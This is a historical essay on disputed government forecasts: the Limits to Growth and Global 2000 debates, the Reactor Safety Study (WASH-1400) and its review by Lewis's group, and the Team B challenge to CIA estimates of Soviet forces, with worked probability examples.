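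RAND, which knew the weaknesses of large models well, also published a critique, Allen's *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975). The paper examined two modified versions of the model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their model's suitability as a policy tool.

### Fifty years of data

In 2008 Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared three of the 1972 model runs with data for 1970 to 2000 on population, births, deaths, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution. He measured the fit by dividing the typical gap between a run and the data by the average size of the data. The standard run fitted well, and the runs with advanced technology or deliberate limits on growth fitted much worse. In 2014 he extended the comparison to 2010, found a similar result, and suggested that the early stages of a collapse might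 be close.

Gaya Herrington, who worked at the accounting firm KPMG, repeated the exercise in 2021 with more recent data and runs from the 2004 edition of the model. The data now fit two other runs more closely than the standard run. In one, which assumes twice the resources, pollution causes a collapse. In the other, which assumes very rapid technological progress, output declines more gently. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data better. The adjusted model still produced a collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

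Later writers have treated such comparisons as support for the book. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) cites studies finding that the data since 1972 "support the key features" of its predictions. The studies show that World3 described a growing world reasonably well, but they cannot confirm the collapse. Nearly all their data come from before the model's runs turn down, when a model that collapses and one that levels off can look almost the same.

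Suppose someone thinks a collapse has a 20 percent chance and a gentle leveling-off has an 80 percent chance. If both models fit the data up to 2020 equally well, that person has no reason to change those estimates. The variables that cause the collapse are also the hardest to measure. Turner used carbon dioxide concentration as a proxy for all long-lived pollution, and nobody knows how much of the world's resources will be usable.

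The dates when the model runs turn down are a better test. In the main scenario of the 1992 sequel, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaks around 2010. In fact, food production per person has risen since 1994, and world industrial output per person was higher in 2025 than in 2010, so the scenario's timing was wrong. Meadows and colleagues had warned against relying on the timing, but if defenders can always postpone the predicted collapse, no amount of continued growth can count as evidence against the prediction.

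The argument over *The Limits to Growth* continues. In the 2026 essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo complains that a recent article in *The Lancet Planetary Health* reproduced the book's scenarios without discussing whether the model was valid. He argues that the book owes its influence less to accurate predictions than to its picture of a world with limits.

### A president orders his own forecast

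The US government soon produced a similar warning. In May 1977 President Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality for a one-year study of how the world's population, resources and environment would change by 2000. The study took more than three years and was published in July 1980. Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century* describes it as a 48-page summary and a 766-page technical report. An outside physicist, Gerald Barney, directed the study, but government agencies supplied most of the projections, so it was only partly an outside assessment.

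The organizers relied on the forecasting tools the government already had. This made the numbers harder for officials to dismiss, but the agencies had built their models separately, so one agency could assume that farmers would have water or energy that another had already assigned to industry. *Global 2000* therefore lacked most of the feedback that drives World3, and its directors thought this probably made the projections too optimistic.

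The Global 2000 report projected that, if policies did not change, the world would have 6.35 billion people by 2000, higher food and energy prices, and heavy losses of forests and species. It also discussed carbon dioxide, on which JASON and Charney's panel had reported the year before. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* remarked that the US government had for the first time "added its full voice" to such warnings.

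Carter lost the election in November 1980, and his officials published a set of recommendations, *Global Future: Time to Act*, days before he left office. Ronald Reagan's administration did not adopt them, and in 1981 it dismissed most of the staff of the Council on Environmental Quality. The dismissals were part of a wider retreat from environmental regulation, so they do not show what officials thought of *Global 2000*. In 1984, however, the US delegation told a United Nations conference in Mexico City that population growth was in itself "a neutral phenomenon", nearly the opposite of the report's view.

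The fullest rebuttal came from outside the government, in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), a collection of essays by critics of the report. Its editors were the economist Julian Simon and Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who had died the year before. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, supported the project. *Global 2000* opens by forecasting that the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. Simon and Kahn reversed this sentence, predicting a world "less crowded (though more populated)", less polluted and more stable.

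| Subject | *Global 2000* | Simon and Kahn | What had happened by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6.35 billion | Growing, but no cause for alarm | About 6.1 billion |
| Food prices, after inflation | About twice the 1970 level | No lasting rise | Well below the 1970 level |
| Oil price, after inflation | Continued increases | No compelling reason to expect a rise | Well below the 1980 level |
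| Forests in poorer countries | 40 percent of the 1978 area gone | Local problems, but not worrying overall | Large losses, but far less than 40 percent |
| Species | Perhaps as many as 20 percent extinct | No evidence of rapid loss | Known extinctions far below 20 percent, though nobody has recorded most species |
| Air pollution | Worse in poorer countries | Vastly exaggerated as a threat | Worse in China and India, better in most rich countries |

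Simon and Kahn were much closer on prices. In 1980 Simon had also bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years, and he won. He was partly lucky, since economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

*Global 2000* did better on population and on pollution in poorer countries. Environmental Health News' *A global I-told-you-so*, written forty years later, calls its assessments "startlingly accurate" and points to air and water pollution in India and China. The article omits the report's forecasts of food and oil prices, which were badly wrong. Dolph (2024), in *The Global 2000 Report*, notes that critics have called it both too pessimistic and too optimistic, and it is easy to support either charge by selecting particular rows of the table.

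Simon and Kahn's worst mistake was about the climate. They wrote that it showed no signs of unusual or threatening change, but every decade since the 1980s has been warmer than the one before.

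## The Reactor Safety Study and its withdrawn endorsement, 1972 to 1979

The Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400 after its document number, was reassuring, whereas most of the reports that governments disowned were alarming. Its sponsor praised it for showing that nuclear power was very safe, then withdrew its endorsement of the summary that presented this conclusion to the public.

### A study to replace bad news

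The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and by the late 1960s it was withholding an embarrassing estimate of the damage a large reactor accident could cause. In 1957 it had published an upper limit for that damage, but it had no good way to estimate how likely such an accident was. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to lower the damage estimate. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the agency that now regulates reactors, explains that the new estimate was higher because reactors had become larger. A contractor then estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC did not believe these odds and left the update unpublished.

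In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In August 1972 the AEC told the committee that the results would help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for accidents.

The AEC wanted an outsider to lead the study to give it some independence. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in March 1972. Rasmussen warned him that a lack of data might make the results inaccurate. Hanauer noted that they might have to learn by trying.

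The study was only partly independent. Rasmussen directed it as a paid AEC consultant, but Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day, mostly at the AEC's headquarters. About ten of the sixty participants were AEC employees, and the rest came from national laboratories, private laboratories and universities. The work took three years and cost about $4 million. In 1974, before it was finished, AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Congress abolished the AEC that year because its job of promoting the nuclear industry conflicted with its job of regulating it, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the study in January 1975.

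### How to estimate an accident that has never happened

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a meltdown by combining the probabilities of smaller failures that engineers had seen, because no American commercial reactor of the kind it studied had ever melted its fuel.

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traces what could follow. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and some of the paths end with a melted core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If several parts must all fail to cause it, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small.

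For example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps can cool the core, and each fails 1 time in 100. Both need the same starting signal, which fails 1 time in 10,000. The chance that emergency cooling fails is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

Multiplying by the chance of a broken pipe gives 0.001 × 0.0002, or one core melt in 5 million years.

Now suppose the plant also loses outside power once in 10 years. The backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and when they do, the crew fails to restore power soon enough 1 time in 100. That last figure is a conditional probability because it applies only when the generators have already failed. This sequence has a yearly chance of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Adding the chances of the two sequences gives 1.2 in a million.

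Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates assumes that one failure does not make the other more likely. But a mechanic might have adjusted both pumps wrongly. If one pump has a 1 in 10 chance of failing when the other fails, both fail 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The pipe-break sequence becomes more than five times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

In March 1975, while the study team was finishing its work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. Operators improvised and shut the reactor down safely.

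### One chance in 20,000

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year, or about 14 percent over 30 years. This was higher than many experts had expected. But the study team thought the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody, because the radioactivity would mostly stay inside the plant or in the ground beneath it. The worst accident the team calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, and its probability was about one in a billion per reactor per year.

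The Executive Summary compared these risks with more familiar ones. The table gives the average time between events in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
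| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The reactor figures include only people who would die soon after the accident. The team explained in a footnote that the other hazards had no comparable data on later deaths, but radiation does much of its harm through cancers that appear decades later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the team expected about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year among ten million exposed people, or about 5,000 cases if that rate lasted 30 years. The study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths from an accident of the same likelihood, so the table leaves out nearly all of the harm.

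### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained that the NRC's presentation of the study made its conclusions look too certain and complete. He asked for independent experts to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman offered a technical review instead, and the agency appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study a conscientious and honest effort. The group judged event and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more.

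The reviewers were much harder on the calculations. For example, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If 1 percent of single failures had a cause that disabled all three, the chance was 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product to get 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind".

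Lewis and colleagues also objected to the team's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire. Four valves that kept the reactor at low pressure had failed after five and a half hours, and the team had calculated a 63 percent chance that they would fail sooner. But the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that went 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

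Some of the errors made reactors look safer than they were, and others made them look more dangerous. The team had probably underestimated fires, earthquakes and shared causes of failure, but it had given operators too little credit for improvising. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study's margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too small. One reason was that the team had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred.

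The reviewers' finding on uncertainty was challenged. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry research institute's conclusion that the margins were perhaps too small but "not necessarily" greatly so. The reviewers had not calculated better margins, so the size of the error remained a matter of judgment. Their criticism of the Executive Summary was easier to check. They said it addressed the public in a "soothing tone" and understated both the full consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the numbers.

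Lewis and colleagues also criticized the NRC for neglecting the study's warnings. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances that force a shutdown contributed heavily to the risk. The NRC had embraced the study's reassurance, but its research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

### What the NRC withdrew

On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the review's findings. It disowned the Executive Summary and the figure for overall risk, and agreed that the study's risk estimates "should not be used uncritically" and that the study's peer review had been inadequate. This did not mean that the NRC now considered reactors dangerous, since its reviewers had been unable to say whether the figure was too high or too low.

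Instructions attached to the statement, which Hendrie sent to Congress, limited how the staff could use the study. They could use its probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They could not base the licensing of a particular site on the study's model of how radiation would spread and harm people. They also had to find out how much past decisions had relied on the study.

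Newspapers covered these distinctions in less detail. *The New York Times* used the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". The following week, the presenter introduced *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, by saying that opponents of nuclear energy had received "a psychological boost".

Because of the statement, the NRC also had to explain why it considered reactors safe enough to license. On January 22, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that they urgently needed a short public answer, "which we should have done long since". He expected the answer to rely heavily on the industry's safety record. On February 26, the NRC's chairman made the same argument to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (Hendrie, 1979), citing about 440 reactor-years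 of commercial operation in support of the NRC's approach.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not deliver water. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators, misled, shut down pumps that the core needed.

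The accident began with the kind of small leak that Rasmussen's team had warned about. Before the study, safety engineers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which the pressure drops quickly and high-volume pumps can flood the core automatically. In a small leak the pressure can stay high, so the plant needs different pumps and depends more on its operators.

Wellock writes that the study had "prophetically" identified the weaknesses behind the accident. The team had identified the general weaknesses, but not this sequence of events. Bartel points out that none of the study's trees for a pressurized-water reactor had operators misreading an instrument and therefore turning off pumps they needed. The team had also analyzed a reactor from a different manufacturer, with different steam generators.

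The accident also supported the team's view that a damaged core need not cause a public disaster. Little radiation escaped, and the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. This was a limited test, because in the study's most dangerous accidents the containment building failed.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was evidence for a core-melt rate of one in 4,000 per reactor-year, the top of the study's range, over its figure of one in 20,000. Over 440 reactor-years, the chance of a core melt would have been about 10 percent at the higher rate and about 2 percent at the lower, so one accident can't settle which was better. The accident also counted against relying on the safety record, as Hendrie had done a month earlier, because a few hundred accident-free reactor-years cannot show that accidents are as rare as one in 20,000.

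### The method returns

The study had some influence even before the Three Mile Island accident. It had traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with check valves, which the affected plants had addressed by 1978. The Lewis review then led the NRC to fill gaps in the work with new studies, most of which started after the accident. Researchers developed separate methods for earthquakes, fires and human error. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, an interim policy, cited the accident as a reason to consider severe but very unlikely accidents in environmental reviews.

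The 1975 study had identified a complete loss of electric power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima in Japan disabled emergency power and vital systems together, and three reactors melted down. Outside power and backup generators are meant to protect a plant independently, but multiplying their failure rates would miss a shared cause like this one.

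In 1990 the NRC published a successor study of five plants, which used more than fifteen years of new data and found them safer than the 1975 study had. Owners had improved many plants after Three Mile Island, so this result does not show that the old figure was right for the reactors of the 1970s. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His assessment is generous, since his own group had doubted the study's treatment of fires and earthquakes, and later researchers had to study both separately.

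In 1995 the NRC decided to use probabilistic risk assessment, as the method is now called, in all regulatory matters where the data and techniques were good enough. A 1998 guide applies it to changes in a plant's license. The owner estimates how much a change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC generally considers an increase of less than one in a million very small, and does not normally consider proposals that would add more than one in 100,000. A 2004 guide explains how to judge whether an assessment is good enough to use. A low estimate is not enough for approval, because the NRC also relies on engineering judgment, fixed design requirements and several layers of protection.

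## Team B and the CIA's estimates of the Soviet Union, 1976 onward

In 1976, the director of central intelligence let outsiders review the government's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The best-known group, Team B, consisted only of critics. Team B's report admits that the organizers "deliberately selected" people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. By contrast, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose reviewers for the Reactor Safety Study a year later, it appointed both past critics and past defenders of the work.

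Most accounts use "Team B" for only one of the three outside panels, the one on Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that panel, which argued that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Most of its specific warnings turned out to be wrong, but its complaint about how the agencies reached their conclusions was reasonable.

### A decade of low forecasts

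The dispute began with the US intelligence agencies' failure to forecast the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles. They predicted far too many in the early 1960s and far too few for the rest of the decade. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares their forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. Garthoff was not neutral, since he had worked on the estimates and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, but the figures come from the estimates.

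| Forecast issued | Date forecast | Launchers expected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would stop building missiles once it had enough to deter an attack. Air Force intelligence, usually the most alarmed, was only slightly more accurate, expecting 600 to 900 launchers in 1970. The agencies did not conclude until 1969 that Moscow wanted at least rough equality with the United States. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, publicized the low forecasts in the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

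The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the intelligence agencies were still underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Gerald Ford a "competitive analysis", in which a second team would study the agencies' secret data to see whether it supported different conclusions.

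The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes what followed. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in progress, and the agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated its proposal in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed to the experiment.

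### Three panels and twelve weeks

One panel studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Pipes's panel studied what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. Members of the advisory board helped choose the participants. Pipes's panel included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report, and Paul Wolfowitz, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

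"Team A" was the government analysts already writing the 1976 National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. They came from several agencies, disagreed among themselves, and had to cover many more subjects than the outsiders did. The two sides worked mostly apart and met formally three times after the panels had finished their first drafts. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with some of the best-known and most articulate defense experts in the country.

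Pipes's panel had twelve weeks. According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed on August 18 to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the existing estimate relied on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The CIA had not yet put together the panel's library of documents. The members seem to have reached a conclusion before reviewing the evidence, though some already knew the estimates well, and Graham had run one of the agencies that helped write them.

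The members disagreed about the purpose of the Soviet buildup. In September, Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, replied that Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons against them. The report included both views.

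### The case against the estimates

Team B mainly accused the agencies' analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. It argued that the agencies relied too much on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which showed which weapons the Soviet Union had but not what it wanted them for. Without that information, in its view, analysts unconsciously assumed that Soviet leaders shared American goals, such as deterring an attack, limiting the arms race and freeing money for civilians. The panel wanted them to pay more attention to "soft" evidence, including Russian history, Soviet military writing and what Soviet leaders told their own people.

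The panel concluded from this evidence that Soviet leaders rejected mutual assured destruction, the American idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. It thought they hoped to defeat capitalism without a war but were preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It said the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983, and that Soviet leaders "may well expect" to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. The panel gave no probability for this.

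Civil defense was an important part of the case. The panel pointed to shelters, evacuation drills and more than 700 protected military facilities, and estimated that civil defense cost about $1 billion a year. According to a Soviet manual, such measures could limit losses to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population. The panel saw no reason why the Soviet Union should not reach its goal of keeping casualties below 10 million. It reasoned that a government that accepted mutual destruction would not spend so much on surviving, though a government might also build shelters because it feared attack.

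The panel also thought the agencies had misjudged the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Most of the agencies believed it could fly about 2,800 miles and return without refueling, while a new CIA analysis put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. The CIA therefore saw the Backfire mainly as a weapon against Europe and China. The panel answered that tanker aircraft could extend its range, and that the United States planned to use the shorter-range FB-111 against Soviet targets in this way. It expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, which seemed too many for nearby targets alone.

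The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered because the United States kept 1,000 of its Minuteman missiles in concrete silos. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of their target. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*c*)²)

If *R* is 300 meters and the attacker aims two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 458 silos survive when *c* is 400 meters, 250 when it is 300, and only 44 when it is 200. A modest error in estimating accuracy can therefore greatly change the number of silos expected to survive. In September Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel told Pipes's group that nobody had data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. His panel still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the agencies had estimated.

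American missile submarines could retaliate even if an attack destroyed the silos, provided the submarines stayed hidden. The agencies thought the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B objected that Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without sound. Given this work, it found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the United States knowing.

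In its weakest argument, the panel treated Soviet research as evidence of a threat and the lack of results as a sign that the threat might be hidden. Almost nothing analysts could have observed would have counted against this argument. The panel's claim that a Soviet breakthrough was possible was easier to defend, but a breakthrough is possible in most research.

### The agencies and the Senate respond

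The government distanced itself from the report. A note at the front says that the report does not represent the views of the director of central intelligence, and in December 1976 the CIA refused to declassify it. In private, the agencies' staff partly agreed with it. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft assessment from that February, says that the panel's alternative view "is asserted, not documented". But the staff had reviewed the estimates since 1960 and found that the charge of mirror-imaging was justified. Few analysts had time to study Soviet military writing in depth, partly because officials kept asking them for hard facts.

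The staff rejected the panel's suggestion that estimators had played down the Soviet build-up to help arms control. Forecasts in the 1960s were low because analysts had concentrated on current building programs and had little evidence about what might come next. The staff also checked several recent estimates for unsupported comparisons of American and Soviet strength, and found that about half of the comparisons had reasonable support.

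The Senate committee published its review in February 1978, without trying to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the advisory board had been entitled to ask for an outside review, and that the two technical panels had "clearly made a constructive contribution" through a real exchange with the agencies. It found the discussions with Pipes's panel less useful. The panel's members were drawn from a narrow range of opinion, which the committee thought had settled the outcome in advance. They also spent much of their time criticizing old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one.

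Someone had leaked parts of the dispute to the press, where they appeared garbled and one-sided. The committee could not find out who was responsible, but thought the leaks had made the experiment less valuable. It also criticized the agencies, calling their discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful". It recommended more outside reviews, but with a wider range of experts and closer supervision.

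The committee was right to worry about the choice of members, because that choice affects how much a reader can learn from a panel's verdict. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the agencies have badly understated a danger. A panel of known pessimists might warn of the danger 95 percent of the time if the agencies have badly understated it and 85 percent of the time if they haven't, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 32 percent. If a mixed panel would give a warning 70 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, its warning should raise the estimate to 60 percent. The pessimists may still have good arguments, but the reader has to check each one.

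Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, was one of three senators who added their own views. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already register dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. He saw some value in worst-case analysis, but he wanted the president to get an estimate of what was likely to happen.

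Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought it natural to choose critics to find out why earlier estimates had failed. Anyone planning a similar review in 1962, he wrote, would have picked people who had doubted the missile gap. He noticed that Team B's views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. He proposed judging the two sides by how well they predicted and explained events, and he thought the agencies had mostly failed that test.

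Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, objected that the committee could not assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He thought the agencies had been wrong for ten years in a row and had confined dissenters to "little footnotes". He wanted competing teams to make the best case for each reading of the evidence. Wallop's objection is strong, since the balance of a panel does not determine whether its conclusions are right.

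### How the claims turned out

The Pipes panel does badly on Moynihan's test. The table compares some of its main claims with later evidence, mostly as Garthoff reports it.

| Subject | The panel in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-20 mobile missiles | Easy to convert to intercontinental range | No conversions |
| Submarine detection | New systems possibly in use already | No such threat appeared |
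| Civil defense | Casualties could stay below 10 million | About 40 million immediate casualties even with full shelters and evacuation, according to a 1980 US estimate |
| Military spending | No restraint from the civilian economy | Growth of about 2 percent a year from 1976, with almost none in weapons purchases |

The Soviet Union did not have about 500 Backfires built until the early 1990s, and it used them for missions around Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected. The civil defense figures remain untested and come from the same agencies the panel was criticizing, but they make it hard to believe that Soviet leaders felt safe. The 1980 estimate was 85 million immediate deaths without shelters or evacuation.

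The panel was right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending. In 1976, before the panel met, the CIA had roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defense. It raised the estimate mainly because Soviet weapons cost more to make than analysts had thought, not because there were more of them. A less efficient arms industry puts a heavier burden on the rest of the economy, so the new evidence made economic limits on military spending more likely.

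The outsiders' record on missile accuracy is mixed. They were right that the agencies had underestimated it in the early 1970s. But after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, the agencies raised their figures too far and predicted that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, a danger people called the "window of vulnerability". By early 1984 the agencies had lowered their accuracy figures again, and their next estimate moved the date to the early 1990s. The Senate had praised the technical panels for working well with the agencies, which is not evidence that the accuracy panel's conclusions were correct.

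Soviet archival documents later undermined the idea of a window of vulnerability. Podvig (2008) examined them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* and found that American estimates had substantially overstated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. The Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike. According to Podvig, the evidence strongly suggests that Soviet leaders never sought this ability and planned to retaliate instead.

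Former Soviet officials gave a similar account to a Pentagon contractor around the end of the Cold War. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarizes their testimony that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role, and that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. The technical records support their account, though retired officers have a reason to present themselves as cautious.

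The interviews also suggest that Soviet officers, much like Pipes's panel, mistook the other side's construction for evidence of a plan for war. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and not very well protected, and concluded that the United States must intend to fire first, since such missiles would be a poor choice for retaliation. The panel had inferred from the strong protection of Soviet command posts that Moscow was preparing to fight and win.

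The charge of mirror-imaging is harder to judge. The agencies' staff accepted it, and Garthoff gives a clear example. American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would aim at Europe and Asia, because they cared most about weapons that could reach the United States. Garthoff writes that critics of mirror-imaging had overlooked this example, but Team B devoted several pages to it.

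The agencies' most important failure, though, was expecting the Soviet Union to settle for fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States, and *more* mirror-imaging might have helped. The United States had decided that it needed over 1,000 of these missiles for deterrence. An analyst who assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans would have predicted that they would want about the same number.

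Pipes defended the panel in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that the agencies had projected American ideas about deterrence onto people who did not share them, and that his panel had been right to study Soviet strategy on its own terms. In a 2003 interview with *The Boston Globe*, he said the panel had dealt with only one question, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. He thought documents from Polish archives had settled the matter by showing that the Soviet Union had planned to use nuclear weapons if war came.

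Pipes was right that Soviet military planners prepared to fight with nuclear weapons and did not simply copy American theory. The interviews also support part of his case, since Soviet officials wanted their nuclear forces to stop the United States from imposing its will in Europe. But a plan to use nuclear weapons once a war has started does not show that leaders expected to win an intercontinental war. NATO, too, planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing in Europe. The panel's report also made claims about bombers, submarines, missiles and spending, which readers used to judge the danger.

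The agencies also made many mistakes, as the panel's defenders can fairly point out. According to Garthoff, a CIA evaluation in 1989 found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. The agencies expected 10 of 17 new systems too early and only one too late. But these errors are awkward for the panel's case, because they ran in the same direction as its own and began two years before it met. The panel was correcting for the low forecasts of the 1960s when the estimates were already too high. At a September meeting of the outside panels, one participant, whose name the CIA has removed from the minutes, had warned that periods of underestimation and overestimation tended to alternate.

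### From the panel to the Reagan administration

The panel's direct effect on the estimates was small. In December 1976 *The New York Times* carried a claim that the panel had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called that claim incorrect. The new estimate did say that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to come out of a nuclear war better off than the United States. The military agencies dissented in favor of a more alarming view, and the State Department in favor of a less alarming one. Garthoff thinks the panel encouraged the military dissenters and made some of the CIA's language more cautious, but he attributes the main changes in later estimates to new evidence.

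The National Institute for Public Policy takes the opposite view. Its 2025 introduction to excerpts from Team B's report credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The best evidence for this is procedural. The panel had asked the agencies to make their comparisons of American and Soviet forces explicit, and in early 1977 the director of central intelligence's office told the advisory board that estimates would label such judgments and explain their basis.

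The panel wanted a White House official to protect the estimates from pressure and a new team of outsiders to challenge them about every two years. These larger proposals were not adopted at the time. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter abolished the advisory board that had sponsored the panel. The idea of competitive analysis survived, and Wolfowitz sat on a 1998 commission that reviewed the agencies' work on missile threats.

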